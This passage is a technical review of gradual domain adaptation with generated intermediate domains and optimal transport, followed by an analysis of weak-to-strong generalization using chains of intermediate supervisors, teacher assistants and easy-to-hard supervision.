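The samples are small as well. The flow experiments use 2,000 portraits at each end and 4,000 digits, while He and colleagues used 50,000 digits. An accuracy near 85% on 2,000 portraits has a sampling error of about 1.6 points either way, not counting variation between training runs. A lead of a point or two on Portraits is therefore doubtful, but sampling error is too small to explain the larger differences on the digits.

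He and colleagues' Rotated MNIST has a different weakness: every source digit has an exact counterpart in the target. Natural data almost never have such counterparts, yet GOAT failed even on this data set when it was given no real intermediate domains.

Later papers sometimes mix results from these settings. Huang and colleagues compare their flow method, FlowGDA, with GOAT and the normalizing flow in one table. Their GOAT figures match the best results in the grid, which used three or four real domains. Their normalizing-flow figures match those of Zhuang and colleagues, which came from the eight-number embeddings and, it seems, no real domains. FlowGDA uses real domains throughout, so its 34-point lead over the normalizing flow on Rotated MNIST can't be credited to the method alone.

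### Which real domains are worth having?

FlowGDA's other experiments are more useful for this comparison because they vary the real domains and keep the method fixed. When Huang and colleagues moved a single intermediate domain between 0 and 60 degrees, accuracy was only slightly lower with the domain near either end than at the midpoint, though it varied more between runs. They conclude that having an intermediate domain matters more than its exact position, which agrees with Sagawa and Hino's results.

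An intermediate domain at 30 degrees leaves two steps of 30 degrees, while one at 10 degrees leaves a step of 50. The midpoint therefore minimizes the longest step, which fits Kumar and colleagues' condition that no step be too large.

The error bound that Huang and colleagues prove does not explain the result. Like the bound behind GOAT, it depends on the total path length, so adding a domain can never improve it when the encoder is fixed.

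They also varied the number of real domains.

| Real intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.6 | 94.7 | 80.9 | 71.6 |
| One | 95.1 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 69.2 |
| Two | 96.5 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| Four | 96.8 | 99.2 | 86.4 | 75.5 |
| Six | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

Two domains give about 90% of the total gain on Rotated MNIST and nearly all of it on Color-Shift MNIST. They give only 63% on Portraits and 69% on Cover Type, and on Portraits, going from four domains to six still adds 1.2 points. A regular shift seems to need only a couple of well-placed samples, while more data continues to help with a natural one.

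Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all four data sets, but one domain on Cover Type lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. The table has no error margins, so the drop may be noise. It may also mean that a single sample can represent an irregular shift poorly.

Adding generated steps does not help in the same way as adding real domains. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of E-SUOT's steps on Portraits, accuracy rose and then fell. They suggest that too many steps force the moved examples to match the target too closely. Another likely reason is that generated domains reuse the same photographs instead of adding new ones, as real domains do.

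Most of the benefit of E-SUOT's steps also comes early. Accuracy on Portraits is 71.2% for the source classifier, 81.5% with only the first of the five maps trained, and 86.4% with all five trained. With only the last map trained, it is 74.0%, but this probably understates the benefit of the later maps, because the four untrained maps before the last one may damage the data. With all five untrained, accuracy is 58.6%, well below the source classifier's.

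One practical advantage of generated domains over natural data is that they come in order. FlowGDA gained almost nothing from real domains in random order, so a collection of undated batches may be of little use until someone sorts it.

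## Why can a path built from the two ends give the wrong labels?

Intermediate domains computed only from the source and target add no evidence about how the classes moved. Suppose there are two classes, and two histories could have produced the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but with every target label swapped between them. A classifier that gets a share $a$ of the target right in one history gets $1-a$ right in the other. The method receives the same data in both histories, so its accuracy averages 50% over the two, however many steps it generates. This argument doesn't apply to real intermediate data, because they can differ between the histories.

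Generated steps can still help make better use of the available data. In the toy case where classes at 0 and 4 move to 5 and 9, direct adaptation labels everything B, while steps generated from the same data along the optimal transport plan lead to the right labels. The path succeeds because it is built on the assumption that examples moved as little as possible, which happens to be true in this case. The encoder and the distance measure add further assumptions, because together they determine which examples count as close.

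### Two classes on a circle

Suppose class A is at (1, 0) and class B is at (−1, 0), and both rotate around the origin by an angle $\theta$. The squared distance per point is $2(1-\cos\theta)$ if transport pairs each class with itself and $2(1+\cos\theta)$ if it swaps the classes.

| Rotation | Correct pairing | Swapped pairing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| 60° | 1 | 3 |
| 90° | 2 | 2 |
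| 120° | 3 | 1 |

Transport pairs the classes correctly at 60° and swaps them at 120°. The 120° rotation puts A at (−0.5, 0.87) and B at (0.5, −0.87). Rotating the source by 60° in the opposite direction would put the classes at the same two positions with the labels exchanged. Nothing in the source or target data distinguishes the two rotations, and transport gives the pairing that requires less movement.

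A GOAT path would then move the A examples in a straight line to where the B examples now are. Self-training would follow them easily and get every target label wrong. Shorter steps would not help, because the A examples would still end up where the B examples are.

When the rotation is observed in four steps of 30°, the labels stay with their classes, because at each step the squared distance between paired clusters is 0.27 for the correct pairing and 3.73 for the swapped one. The first observed domain already shows the direction of rotation, because it has a cluster at (0.87, 0.5), and a rotation the other way would have put one at (0.87, −0.5).

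Choosing the geodesic because it is the shortest path gives the wrong answer here. Each real step has a Wasserstein distance of 0.52 (with $p = 2$), so the true path is 2.07 units long, while the swapped path is 1 unit long. Each of the four real steps is the shortest movement between its own endpoints, but the full path they form is not the shortest from source to target.

*Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Rotating the points (1, 0) and (2, 0) by 180° around the origin and then shifting both by 3 to the right makes them exchange places. The set of points is unchanged, so transport maps each point to itself.

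### When is the shortest movement the true one?

Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, proved that transport recovers some shifts exactly. Suppose that every source example $x$ moves to

$$Ax + b$$

where $b$ is a fixed displacement and $A$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix, which stretches or shrinks the data along perpendicular axes without flipping them. If the source examples are all different and all examples have equal weight, the plan with the lowest squared distance pairs each example with its own moved copy. The labels then transfer without error.

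Color-Shift MNIST meets this theorem's conditions in pixel space because its shift only adds a constant. Rotation does not meet them, since a rotation matrix is symmetric only at 0° or 180°. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so transport can also succeed outside them, as it does on the circle at 60°.

Courty and colleagues also rotated the two-moon data set. They used the transport plan to move the labelled source examples onto the target, then trained a classifier on them. The table shows the percentage of target examples that this classifier and an unadapted one got wrong.

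| Rotation | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 70° | 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 0 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 31.2 | 40.0 | 76.4 | 82.8 |
| Optimal transport | 0 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 20.6 | 39.4 | 50.7 |

Transport is much better than no adaptation at every angle above 10°, so its assumption is useful well beyond the cases the theorem covers. But errors appear long before 90°, because the tip of one crescent lies close to the other. At 90° the result is no better than guessing. Courty and colleagues consider this natural, since a rotation of −90° with the labels exchanged would give a similar distribution.

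A small amount of outside evidence can correct the pairing. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, assume that someone has tracked a few examples from source to target. Their method, ReshapeOT, makes movement cheaper in the directions in which those examples moved. If $\Sigma$ is the sum of $(\tilde{x}-\tilde{y})(\tilde{x}-\tilde{y})^\top$ over the tracked pairs, with weights if needed, the new distance is

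$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{(x-y)^\top (I + \eta\Sigma)^{-1} (x-y)}$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the tracked pairs count.

On the circle, one tracked example is enough to make transport produce the correct pairing. At 120°, A moves by (−1.5, 0.87), a squared distance of 3. B moves in the opposite direction along the same line, and the movements in the swapped pairing are at right angles to that line. The transport cost of the correct pairing therefore falls from 3 to $3/(1+3\eta)$, while the cost of the swapped pairing stays at 1. The correct pairing has the lower cost for any $\eta$ above 2/3.

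Naumann and colleagues tested the idea on two moons of 150 points each, with 40 tracked pairs and a version of the distance that allows for curved movement. The table gives the average distance between where the plan sends a point and where it went.

| Rotation | 10° | 30° | 50° | 70° | 90° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport alone | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| With 40 tracked pairs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
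| Same 40 pairs, matched at random | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.18 |

Random matching keeps the same points but loses the record of which point became which. It makes the plan worse at every angle except 90°, so the improvement comes from tracking the points and not from the extra flexibility of the distance.

In another test, Naumann and colleagues used weekly positions of migrating birds. The paths inferred by ordinary transport took many of them east or west in autumn, when they mainly fly south. Adding the routes of just four tracked birds restored the north–south pattern.

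Even without tracked examples, it is reasonable to trust the shortest movement when the shift is small compared with the distance between classes. A good encoder can make this true by placing pictures of the same object close together whatever their style. An encoder that learned to do this from a large outside collection also adds evidence that the source and target do not contain. He and colleagues found that the optimal plan came close to the true pairing on Rotated MNIST. Their result fits the small-shift condition because the real domains had already narrowed each gap to 15 degrees.

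### Checks that pass when every label is wrong

Without target labels, people have to judge a path by other measures, but at 120° the usual measures look perfect for a classifier that gets every target label wrong.

Cycle-consistency, the test that Chen and Chao use to choose the next domain, can miss wrong target labels. Here, the source classifier's boundary is the vertical axis, with A on the right. The classifier labels the target example at (0.5, −0.87) as A, although it belongs to B, and makes the opposite mistake with the other target example. Retraining on these labels tilts the boundary by 60° the wrong way. When the classifier adapts back to the source, it still labels (1, 0) as A and (−1, 0) as B. These match the original source labels, so the test doesn't detect the mistakes.

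The cycle-consistency test would even reject the right classifier if it adapted back to the source in one jump. After following the four real steps, this classifier labels (−0.5, 0.87) as A. Jumping straight back would make it label (1, 0) as B and disagree with every original label. It passes only if it returns through the intermediate domains. Cycle-consistency is therefore good at detecting when adaptation has merged two classes, as in the earlier example where everything became B, but it cannot detect when adaptation has swapped them.

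Confidence can't be used to detect the wrong labels either, because a correct classifier would be just as confident. After retraining, both target examples lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary, as far as the source examples did at the start, and a correct classifier would have the same margin.

This limits the method that He and colleagues suggest for choosing the number of generated domains, which relies on confident pseudo-labels in the target. If the swapped classifier supplies those pseudo-labels, a candidate that gets every label wrong scores 100%, and the correct one scores 0%. The method measures agreement with whichever model supplied the labels, so it is useful when most confident labels are right. That is least certain under large shifts, where people would most want generated domains.

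GGF uses distance to the target to decide when to stop and sometimes to set its step sizes, but this distance has the same weakness. On the circle, it falls to zero even along the swapped path, so the stopping rule can detect when the examples have reached the target but not whether each class is in the right place.

GGF's error bound shows where the assumption enters. Zhuang and colleagues prove that, for any classifier $h$,

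$$\epsilon_\pi(h) \leq \epsilon_{\mu_T}(h) + 2\rho R\, W_1(\mu_T, \pi)$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the error on the target, $\epsilon_{\mu_T}$ is the error on the last generated domain, and $\rho$ and $R$ limit how quickly the loss and the classifier can change. After a swapped move, a classifier trained on the carried labels makes no errors on the last generated domain, and the distance is zero. The bound then gives a target error of zero, but the true error is 100%.

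The proof is valid, but it assumes that the last generated domain and the target have the same labelling function. Zhuang and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because the generated domain is synthetic. But someone without target labels needs to find out whether the carried labels are right for the target, and the assumption takes that for granted. Their classifier term does not show whether the labels are right either, because the boundary moves with the examples.

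Failing one of these checks can reveal merged classes or examples that never reached the target, but passing is weak evidence that the labels are correct unless something else rules out an exchange. On the circle, one labelled target example would be enough to rule it out. Courty and colleagues' method can use such labels by giving an infinite cost to any pair whose known classes differ, which forces the second pair on the circle to be correct as well.

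### When class proportions change

Class proportions can help identify which target cluster belongs to which class if they stay fixed. Suppose A makes up 70% of the source on the circle, and after the 120° rotation the cluster at (−0.5, 0.87) holds 70% of the target. With fixed proportions, that cluster must be A. Otherwise, the classes may have rotated by 60° the other way while A shrank from 70% to 30%, so that cluster would be B.

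Ordinary transport finds the wrong pairing even when proportions are fixed. It sends as much mass as possible to the nearer cluster because the average transport cost is then 1.8, compared with 3 for the correct pairing. The smaller target cluster then receives only A labels, and the larger one receives four parts A to three parts B. A classifier that predicts the majority label in each cluster predicts A everywhere and is right 70% of the time.

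Courty and colleagues add a penalty when source examples from different classes go to the same target example. But if two classes of equal size are swapped completely, there is no penalty, because each target example still receives source examples from only one class. They also assume that both domains have the same class proportions, though they report that small differences do little harm in practice.

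Ordinary transport gives some data the wrong labels when class proportions differ greatly between the source and target, because it has to move all the source mass and fill all the target mass. If a class falls from 63% to 30% of the data, at least 33% of all the mass has to end up in the other class, with the wrong label. Unbalanced transport, which E-SUOT uses, allows the amounts of source and target mass to differ.

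Chen and colleagues tested this on Portraits by resampling the target. Class 1 in the table makes up 63% of the source. The figures are target accuracies.

| Share of class 1 in the target | Source classifier | Balanced transport | Unbalanced transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 35.4 | 55.4 | 64.5 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 61.1 | 78.2 |
| 20% | 47.1 | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 53.2 | 56.7 | 79.8 |
| 40% | 59.6 | 57.7 | 77.7 |
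| 60% | 73.8 | 75.2 | 79.1 |
| 70% | 80.0 | 74.1 | 84.0 |
| 80% | 85.9 | 80.0 | 87.8 |
| 90% | 91.4 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| 100% | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.6 |

Unbalanced transport does best at every proportion, and its lead over balanced transport reaches 23 points when class 1 makes up 30% of the target. Chen and colleagues write that balanced transport makes the classifier worse when either class is missing, but their table shows this only for class 0. When class 1 is missing, balanced transport raises accuracy by 20 points.

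On this target, the source classifier correctly labels 97.1% of class 1 but only 35.4% of class 0, so any method that corrects this bias towards class 1 looks best when class 0 is common. This explains much of the pattern in the gains, but not why unbalanced transport does better than balanced transport, since both start from the same classifier.

Allowing the amounts to differ still does not show which class each sample belongs to. E-SUOT aligns features without pseudo-labels, and its developers say it may be less robust when class proportions or the relation between features and labels changes. They suggest guiding the movement with a classifier, as GGF does, or refining pseudo-labels along the way, but they describe large changes in that relation as an open problem.

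They also suggest that E-SUOT lowers accuracy on some Office-Home pairs because of class mismatch, which they measure by averaging the Wasserstein distance between source and target examples of the same class. The results do not support this explanation well. With FixBi features, the two pairs that lose the most accuracy have class distances of 15 and 21, among the lowest of the 12 pairs, while the two that gain the most have distances of 66 and 67, among the highest. The measure also requires target labels, so it could not be used in practice to predict where accuracy will fall.

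### What the impossibility results rule out

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions make adaptation without target labels possible. They considered these:

- The unlabelled source and target distributions are similar.
- Some available classifier does well on both domains.
- A given input has the same chance of belonging to each class in both domains, an assumption called covariate shift.

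They proved that covariate shift plus only one of the other two conditions does not guarantee success. This holds for every algorithm without target labels, including any that generates intermediate domains.

The circle at 120° shows what happens without similarity. Source and target have no positions in common, so covariate shift holds automatically, and a single straight boundary can classify both domains correctly. But both facts are also true in the other history, where the target labels are swapped, so they cannot determine which labels are right.

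In an example where no classifier suits both domains, source examples lie at the even positions from 0 to 998 on a line, target examples lie at the odd positions from 1 to 999, and a classifier may cut the line only once. Any cut divides the two domains in almost the same proportions, so they are similar by that measure. Covariate shift again holds because they share no positions. But if every source example were labelled A and every target example B, a classifier trained on the source would get the whole target wrong.

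GOAT's theory assumes covariate shift in some feature space. That assumption can still be useful, but the impossibility result means that the features must also bring the two domains close together and let one classifier work well on both. With real intermediate domains, only neighbouring domains have to be close. Generated domains are close to their neighbours by construction, so their closeness is not evidence that their labels are right.

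Ben David and colleagues found a similar problem with reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Some pairs of tasks have identical training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and badly harms it in the other.

Ben-David and Urner gave a partly more hopeful answer in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012). They proved that the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. But in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, and the labelled source sample can stay as small as in ordinary learning. Unlabelled target data are therefore provably useful when the assumptions hold. Generated examples do not count towards the total, because they are computed from examples already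 in it.

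## Can intermediate supervisors be manufactured in the same way?

Domain adaptation deals with a gap between two sets of data, and a similar gap can exist between a labeller and a learner. People cannot reliably check everything a capable model produces, such as a million lines of complicated code, so the labels for such work come from a judge weaker than the model being trained. Sometimes the model still ends up better than its judge, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of human judges.

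Their experiment has three steps, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses:

1. Train a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and it labels new examples.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels, as a ceiling.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

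$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In one test by Burns and colleagues, an old image network with 56.6% accuracy labels photographs for a much stronger one. The stronger network reaches 64.2% with these labels and 74.9% with true ones, so it recovers 7.6 of the 18.3 points between 56.6% and 74.9%, or 42%. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already taught the stronger network most of what it needs, and that the weak labels only have to bring it out.

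PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a model with 43.1% accuracy on multiple-choice questions labels data for a student model 13 times its size. The student reaches 74.7% with these labels and 81.2% with true labels, a PGR of 83%. But it scored 73.8% before any training, which would already count as a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues prefer to measure from the student's starting score, and by that measure the weak labels gave only 12% of the possible improvement.

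The analogy with gradual self-training takes two forms.

| | Gradual self-training | Chain of supervisors | Easy-to-hard supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes at each step | The data | The model that assigns labels | The difficulty of the tasks |
| What stays the same | The kind of model | The distribution of tasks | The kind of model |
| Where the true labels are | In the source domain | In the weak supervisor's training data | On the easy tasks |
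| What lies at the far end | Unlabelled target data | A strong student | Unlabelled hard tasks |

Easy-to-hard supervision is the closer match, because it is a shift in the data.

### Models of intermediate size

The most direct way to make intermediate supervisors is bootstrapping. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the strong student.

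The newest test found no benefit. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 0.5-billion-parameter (0.5B) model to solve maths problems. They then passed its skill to larger models by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every word. The longest chain ran from 0.5B through 1.5B, 3B and 7B to 14B. The table shows the students' best accuracy. In the second method, the score reflects only how reinforcement learning changed the teacher.

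| Student | Standard method: direct | Standard method: chain | Second method: direct | Second method: chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | 61.4 | 60.4 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 72.7 | 70.0 to 71.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| 14B | 77.7 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Most of the differences are about one point, roughly the sampling error on 6,300 test problems, and each figure comes from a single run. The results are therefore good evidence that intermediate models did not help here, but weak evidence that they did harm.

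The chain failed even though its intermediate models were better at maths than the original teacher. The 1.5B model scored 53.0%, compared with 39.8% for the 0.5B model, but the 1.5B model's 3B student ended slightly lower. Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it offers new capabilities, and that each stage may lose some of what the first teacher learned.

Chains have worked better on chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a chain of models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, with and without a filter for bad labels.

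| Labels | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from the 0.6B model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Through a chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Through a chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The filter is a small network that estimates from the supervisor's internal state whether its answer is right. The 0.6B model solves only 6.9% of test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that the filter keeps are correct. Without the filter, the chain adds between 0.5 and 3.1 points. The filter alone adds between 4 and 8, and the chain then adds up to 4 more. However, the filter is trained on puzzles with known solutions, so the filtered chain has a source of correct information that the plain chain lacks.

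The filtered chain beats training on true labels, mainly because the filter selects more useful puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues put true labels on the puzzles selected for direct transfer, the 14B student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the weak labels.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the final student. They found that the value of this bootstrapping depends on the task.

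| Task | Direct transfer | Effect of bootstrapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess puzzles | PGR near 0 for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Clear gain, largest for large students |
| 22 language tasks | PGR above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Small gain in preliminary tests |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | PGR about 10%, almost never above 20% | None |

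They point out that chess was the only setting where PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student grew, so smaller steps would be expected to help only there. The last row supports this explanation, because direct transfer was poor at every gap and smaller steps did not improve it.

The chess result may be confounded by the amount of data. The chain used 50,000 new unlabelled puzzles in each round, 150,000 in total, while direct transfer used only 50,000. Some students with very weak supervisors also did worse than the same model without any training, so part of the gain from bootstrapping may come from avoiding this drop in performance.

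Two other tests used a single intermediate model. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), the intermediate model improved the results of the final student, Mistral-7B. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the intermediate partly protected the final student, GPT-4o mini, from a weak teacher's errors, but the student's accuracy still suffered too much.

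### Assistants between a large teacher and a small student

Distillation normally runs in the other direction, with a large, accurate teacher training a small student to reproduce its outputs. Very large teachers sometimes produce worse students than mid-sized ones do, so some methods put a mid-sized model, called a teacher assistant, between the teacher and the student.

The problem still occurs, but an assistant is not the only remedy. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.4B student with teachers of up to 3.9B. The student's error in predicting text was 0.871 bits per byte with the 1.3B and 2.0B teachers and rose to 0.873 with the largest. When they changed the student so that it could use the final result from each word when processing the next, its error fell from 0.860 to 0.851 as the teachers grew, with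 no reversal. The original increase is tiny, however, and the researchers do not claim that the difference between the two trends is statistically significant.

In *MiCoTA*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger problem with long written reasoning. Training small students on a 32B teacher's solutions made them worse at maths than before. They tried a 14B assistant, then merged its weights from before and after its own training. The merge randomly discards some of the changes that training made to the weights and scales up the rest, without any further training. The merged assistant's solutions are about half as long.

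| Source of the student's training solutions | 1.5B student | 3B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (student before training) | 30.3 | 39.4 |
| 32B teacher | 21.3 | 31.9 |
| 14B assistant | 24.6 | 33.1 |
| 14B assistant with merged weights | 33.0 | 43.3 |

These are average scores over five maths tests. The assistant's intermediate size accounts for only 1 to 3 points, and merging adds another 8 to 10. Much of that gain may come from the shorter solutions.

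Merging weights is the closest of these methods to interpolation, but it is hard to apply to a chain of supervisors. Ding and colleagues merge two versions of the same network, but a 0.5B model and a 14B model have different numbers of weights, so we can't average them directly.

*Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of an assistant. In five tests on image data, using one assistant improved accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points over direct distillation. For a teacher with ten layers and a student with two, the best assistant had four layers, although six is halfway between the two. The four-layer assistant's accuracy was the closest to halfway between the teacher's and the student's. Distilling through every available size (ten, eight, six, four, then two layers) worked best of all. Each reported figure is the highest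 test accuracy from 120 trials with different settings, so such small gains are uncertain. In a later variant, *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020), the teacher and all the assistants train the student together.

None of these results shows that an assistant can help a weak supervisor. The large teacher is more capable than the student, and Mirzadeh and colleagues also train the student on true labels. Their assistant only has to make good information easier to learn, whereas an intermediate supervisor in a weak-to-strong chain has to correct mistakes.

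### Training checkpoints as teachers

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, seem like natural intermediate teachers because they run from an untrained model to the finished one. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden positions in a string contain an odd or even number of ones. Students learned faster from successive checkpoints than from the finished teacher, and the paper proved that students taught this way need fewer examples. The checkpoints give the student a useful learning order that is no longer visible in the finished teacher.

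The benefit comes from using a sequence of checkpoints, as a single early checkpoint is usually a poor teacher. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained the same network for 5, 10, 15 and 100 epochs and found that the more accurate versions taught better.

Even a checkpoint with a good score can be a poor teacher. Bao and colleagues compared a fully trained 1.5B model that scored 63.6% with a 3B checkpoint that scored 66.0%. A 7B student reached 77.5% with the smaller teacher and only 73.8% with the checkpoint. This agrees with a formula they fitted for teachers no larger than the student:

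$$1 - G = 0.97\; N_S^{-0.30}\; N_T^{0.27}\; (1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

Here $G$ is the student's best accuracy, $G_T$ is the teacher's accuracy, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters. If two teachers are equally accurate, the larger one is the worse teacher.

The formula also describes why the maths chain failed. Replacing the 0.5B teacher with the 1.5B intermediate model triples the teacher's size, which raises the student's predicted error by 35%. The teacher's better score lowers it by 21%, for a net increase of about 6%. The researchers used the chain results to fit the formula, so it is not independent evidence about chains. But they left the 3B checkpoint out of the fit, and the formula predicted that student's accuracy to within 0.3 points.

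Someone with only a weak supervisor has no strong teacher to take checkpoints from, and the weak supervisor's own checkpoints are no stronger than the weak supervisor itself.

### Mixing two supervisors' answers

Another way to make an intermediate teacher is to mix outputs, much as GIFT mixes features. *TAID* (2025) does this for distillation. The student's training target starts close to the student's own initial output and gradually moves to the large teacher's output.

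In the weak-to-strong setting, the student's own answers have to take the strong teacher's place. Burns and colleagues train the student towards

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{weak}}(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_{\text{student}}(x)$$

where $f_{\text{weak}}$ is the probability that the weak supervisor gives to "yes", and $\hat{f}_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to its final value, 0.5 or 0.75, over the first fifth of training. Suppose the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student favours "yes". The target starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.7 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the student's answer wins.

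On the language tasks, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. For small students, it was slightly worse than ordinary training. The gain for the largest student was far larger than the effect of bootstrapping on the same tasks.

The method works when the student's confident answers are more reliable than the weak labels, and otherwise it reinforces the student's mistakes. The largest models were already fairly capable at these tasks. On many of the tasks, showing a model five examples with correct answers worked about as well as training it. The rounding also requires known class proportions. It counts exactly half of each batch as "yes", which is right only because the researchers had balanced the data.

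### Combining several weak supervisors

If no single supervisor is good enough, combining several weak ones might produce a better one. The simplest approach is to keep only the examples they agree on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this with two weak supervisors on multiple-choice questions.

| Labels used | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supervisor, unfiltered | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
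| Two supervisors in agreement | 76.7 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| One supervisor, filtered by its internal state | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

Agreement helped the OLMo2 student and slightly harmed both Qwen3 students. Two weak models may share the same mistakes, and agreement cannot reveal these.

*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak models with AdaBoost, a method that trains models one after another, giving more weight to examples the earlier ones got wrong, and then combines their votes. For one pair of neighbouring sizes, GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, PGR exceeded 100%, meaning the student did better with the combined weak labels than with true ones. But when the smallest GPT-2 models supervised GPT-2-xl or larger students on harder questions than the supervisors had trained on, combining them made the supervisor more accurate without improving the students, as in the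 maths chain.

Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, use specialists instead of models that all do the same job. Their weak supervisors use AlexNet, an image network from 2012. One generalist covers all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and then 2, 4 and finally 8 specialists divide the classes among them. At each stage, the method works as follows:

1. For each picture, choose the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction.
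2. Discard labels on which the specialist and the student clearly disagree.
3. Retrain the student on the remaining labels, then move on to the next, larger group of specialists.

This is a manufactured sequence of supervisors, each better than the last. If an oracle picks the right specialist for every picture, each doubling of the number of specialists adds more than 5 points to label accuracy. When the student chooses instead, it gets about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, where six specialists each cover one style of picture, such as sketches or photographs, the improvement was 14% to 17%.

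The choice of specialist is the weak point. A specialist can only assign labels from its own classes, so if the student misclassifies a wolf as a dog and the picture goes to the dog specialist, the label will be some breed of dog. The student may then accept that label because it is consistent with the original mistake. Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition, and they say it is unclear whether their results apply to language.

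### From easy tasks to hard ones

People can often label easy tasks reliably even when they cannot judge hard ones. A model trained on the easy tasks could then label slightly harder ones, and so on.

Recent evidence shows that training on easier problems can help a model judge labels for harder ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on MATH, a set of maths problems with known answers, and used it to select from a weak model's answers to harder problems. The weak model solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. Training a 4B student on the selected answers raised its AIME score from 10.9% to 22.0%, while training on true labels raised it to 22.9%. Training on unfiltered answers gave 19.6%, so the filter added only 2.4 points.

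Earlier studies also found that skills learned on easy problems carry over well to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), training on easy questions improved results on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. Easy data can work better when they are cheaper to collect or have fewer wrong labels, but the benefit may shrink when the difference in difficulty is large. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained a model on easy problems to judge solutions step by step, then used its judgements to train another model on hard problems. The second model reached 34.0% accuracy, against 33.0% for the previous best model, which had trained on problems of every level. A judge trained on introductory coding problems also helped choose better solutions to interview and competition problems.

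Chess shows the limits more clearly, because every puzzle has a difficulty rating based on people's attempts to solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with true labels, setting the maximum rating between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than without training, and sometimes slightly worse.

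This resembles the pattern that makes gradual self-training useful, in which a short step works but a long one fails. A natural next experiment would have a model trained on puzzles up to 1,200 label those between 1,200 and 1,500, then retrain it and continue upwards. Burns and colleagues measured only the first step. By analogy, more steps would reach 2,000, but this inference could easily be wrong, since label errors may build up or hard puzzles may need skills that easier ones do not teach.

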